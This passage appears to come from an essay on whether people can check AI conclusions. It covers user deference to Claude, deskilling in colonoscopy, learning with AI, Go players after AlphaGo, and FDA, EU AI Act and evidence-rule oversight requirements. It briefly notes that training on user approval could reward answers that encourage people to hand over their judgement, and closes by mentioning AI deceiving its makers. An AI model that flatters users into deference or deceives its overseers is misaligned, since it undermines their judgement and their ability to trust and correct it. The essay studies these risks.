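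Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But a rating of "severe" counts as agreement on that measure even if the human chose "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief.

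Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that deference had harmed users, such as users saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They didn't treat deference itself as harmful, since a patient who takes Claude's correct advice about gout loses nothing by deferring. They found evidence that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher because many people never come back to complain.

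Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. Training models on such ratings could therefore reward answers that encourage people to hand over their judgement. The users may also have wanted to hand it over and been content with the result, so approval alone can't show whether their trust was justified.

None of these figures shows how often people *should* have checked. A survey can't distinguish reasonable reliance from carelessness if it treats an unchecked restaurant recommendation like an unchecked drug dose. Researchers would have to ask about the stakes and find out whether the AI's answers were right.

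### Skill after AI arrives

People who decide to check an AI's conclusions also need the ability to do so, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had introduced AI, the doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

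The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

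But other things besides the doctors' skill could have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which might have shown the same drop over the same winter.

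Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% rate without AI a few months earlier. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as trials generally suggest, something else probably lowered detection. Doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would produce the same pattern. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and test all the doctors without it at the same intervals.

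### Learning with AI's help

Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers, mostly junior, complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, that half averaged 50% and the other half averaged 67%. The group with the assistant had finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

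The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's program. Developers who asked the AI to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The developers also took the quiz straight after the task, so it can't show what happens over a year of work.

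Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a larger experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it then did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. AI can therefore help people practise without weakening their skills, at least when it is designed to.

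### Better players after better programs

Professional Go players improved after AI surpassed them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

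An AI supplied the scores, so part of the improvement could be players copying moves that programs rate highly. That matters less in Go than it would in ethics, because games have winners and programs that play this way beat every human. The players may still have memorised good openings without understanding them. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, which fits that explanation, although players can also learn from programs why an opening works.

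The doctors in Poland may have lost skill while the Go players gained it, and differences in how they work could explain why. Professional Go players must play tournaments without AI, so they practise unaided and lose if they have learned nothing. They can also play out a surprising move against the program until they see what it achieves. Doctors whose screens highlight growths don't get practice at noticing them alone, and they may never find out which ones they missed. People who want to keep the ability to check AI should probably work more like the Go players, with regular unaided practice and results that reveal their mistakes.

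### When a clinician can review the basis

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so the software doesn't need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before sale. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

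When a program recommends a drug for gout, a doctor can check its reasoning if it shows her the patient's uric acid level, the relevant passage of a guideline and why that passage applies. If it gives only a score from a neural network, she has nothing comparable to review. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works and how well it did in validation. The guidance treats urgent decisions differently because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check.

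The 2026 revision is more permissive in one respect. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. A single answer is more convenient but gives the doctor less to compare. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who could read an AI's citations still followed much of its wrong advice, so giving doctors the basis for a recommendation doesn't guarantee that they will review it well.

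Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images is a device however well its conclusions are explained, and so is much software that advises patients directly. The law therefore lets doctors use some conclusions they can't check, as long as someone has tested the software that produced them.

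### Oversight and two pairs of eyes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong recommendations misled even physicians with training in AI.

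The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a station's cameras with a photograph on a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under European or national law.

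The second person helps most if the two don't make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, independently of the other, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. Now suppose half the false matches are close lookalikes, and each reviewer independently confirms 40% of those and none of the rest. Each reviewer still confirms 20% overall, but both confirm 8%. Face recognition systems tend to pick out lookalikes, so the second case is probably more realistic.

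These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already regulate.

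### Machine evidence in court

A prosecutor might offer a program's conclusion that the voice on a recording is the defendant's. If an expert witness presents that conclusion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the prosecutor to show that the expert more likely than not used enough data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the case. If the prosecutor offers the program's output without an expert, the output might avoid that test, even though no one can cross-examine the program.

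The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. It would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until 16 February 2026. Under the usual timetable for such rules, it could not take effect before December 2027.

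The court would ask about the source of the identification, so neither the judge nor the jury would have to be able to identify the voice themselves. The committee's draft note suggests asking whether the process has been validated in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. A program that identifies voices correctly in 99% of studio recordings may do much worse on a shout in a noisy street. The judge would have to decide this instance of the carry-over problem before the evidence reached the jury.

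### What each rule requires

| Rule | Must a person be able to check the conclusion? | What if nobody can? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA exemption | Yes, a health professional must be able to review its basis | The software is a device, and the FDA may require evidence about the software itself |
| Article 14, high-risk systems in general | No, but people must be able to interpret and override the output | People may still use the system if it meets the Act's other requirements, including accuracy |
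| Article 14, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people must confirm each match, with some exceptions | They may not act on the match |
| Proposed Rule 707 | No | The court may admit the output if the method and its use in the case are reliable |

Only the biometric rule requires a person to check each conclusion before anyone acts on it. This check is practical because people can compare two faces without knowing how the system matched them, though they may do it badly. But like Kempt and Nagel's second opinion, such a check would not help with a system that detects a disease in scans that look normal to every doctor.

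The rules that require only reliability can cover such a system, but someone must be able to test it. A hospital can compare the disease detector's findings with what later happens to its patients. Neither a second reviewer nor a validation study on known cases would provide comparable assurance about a program's claim that another AI system will never deceive its makers.
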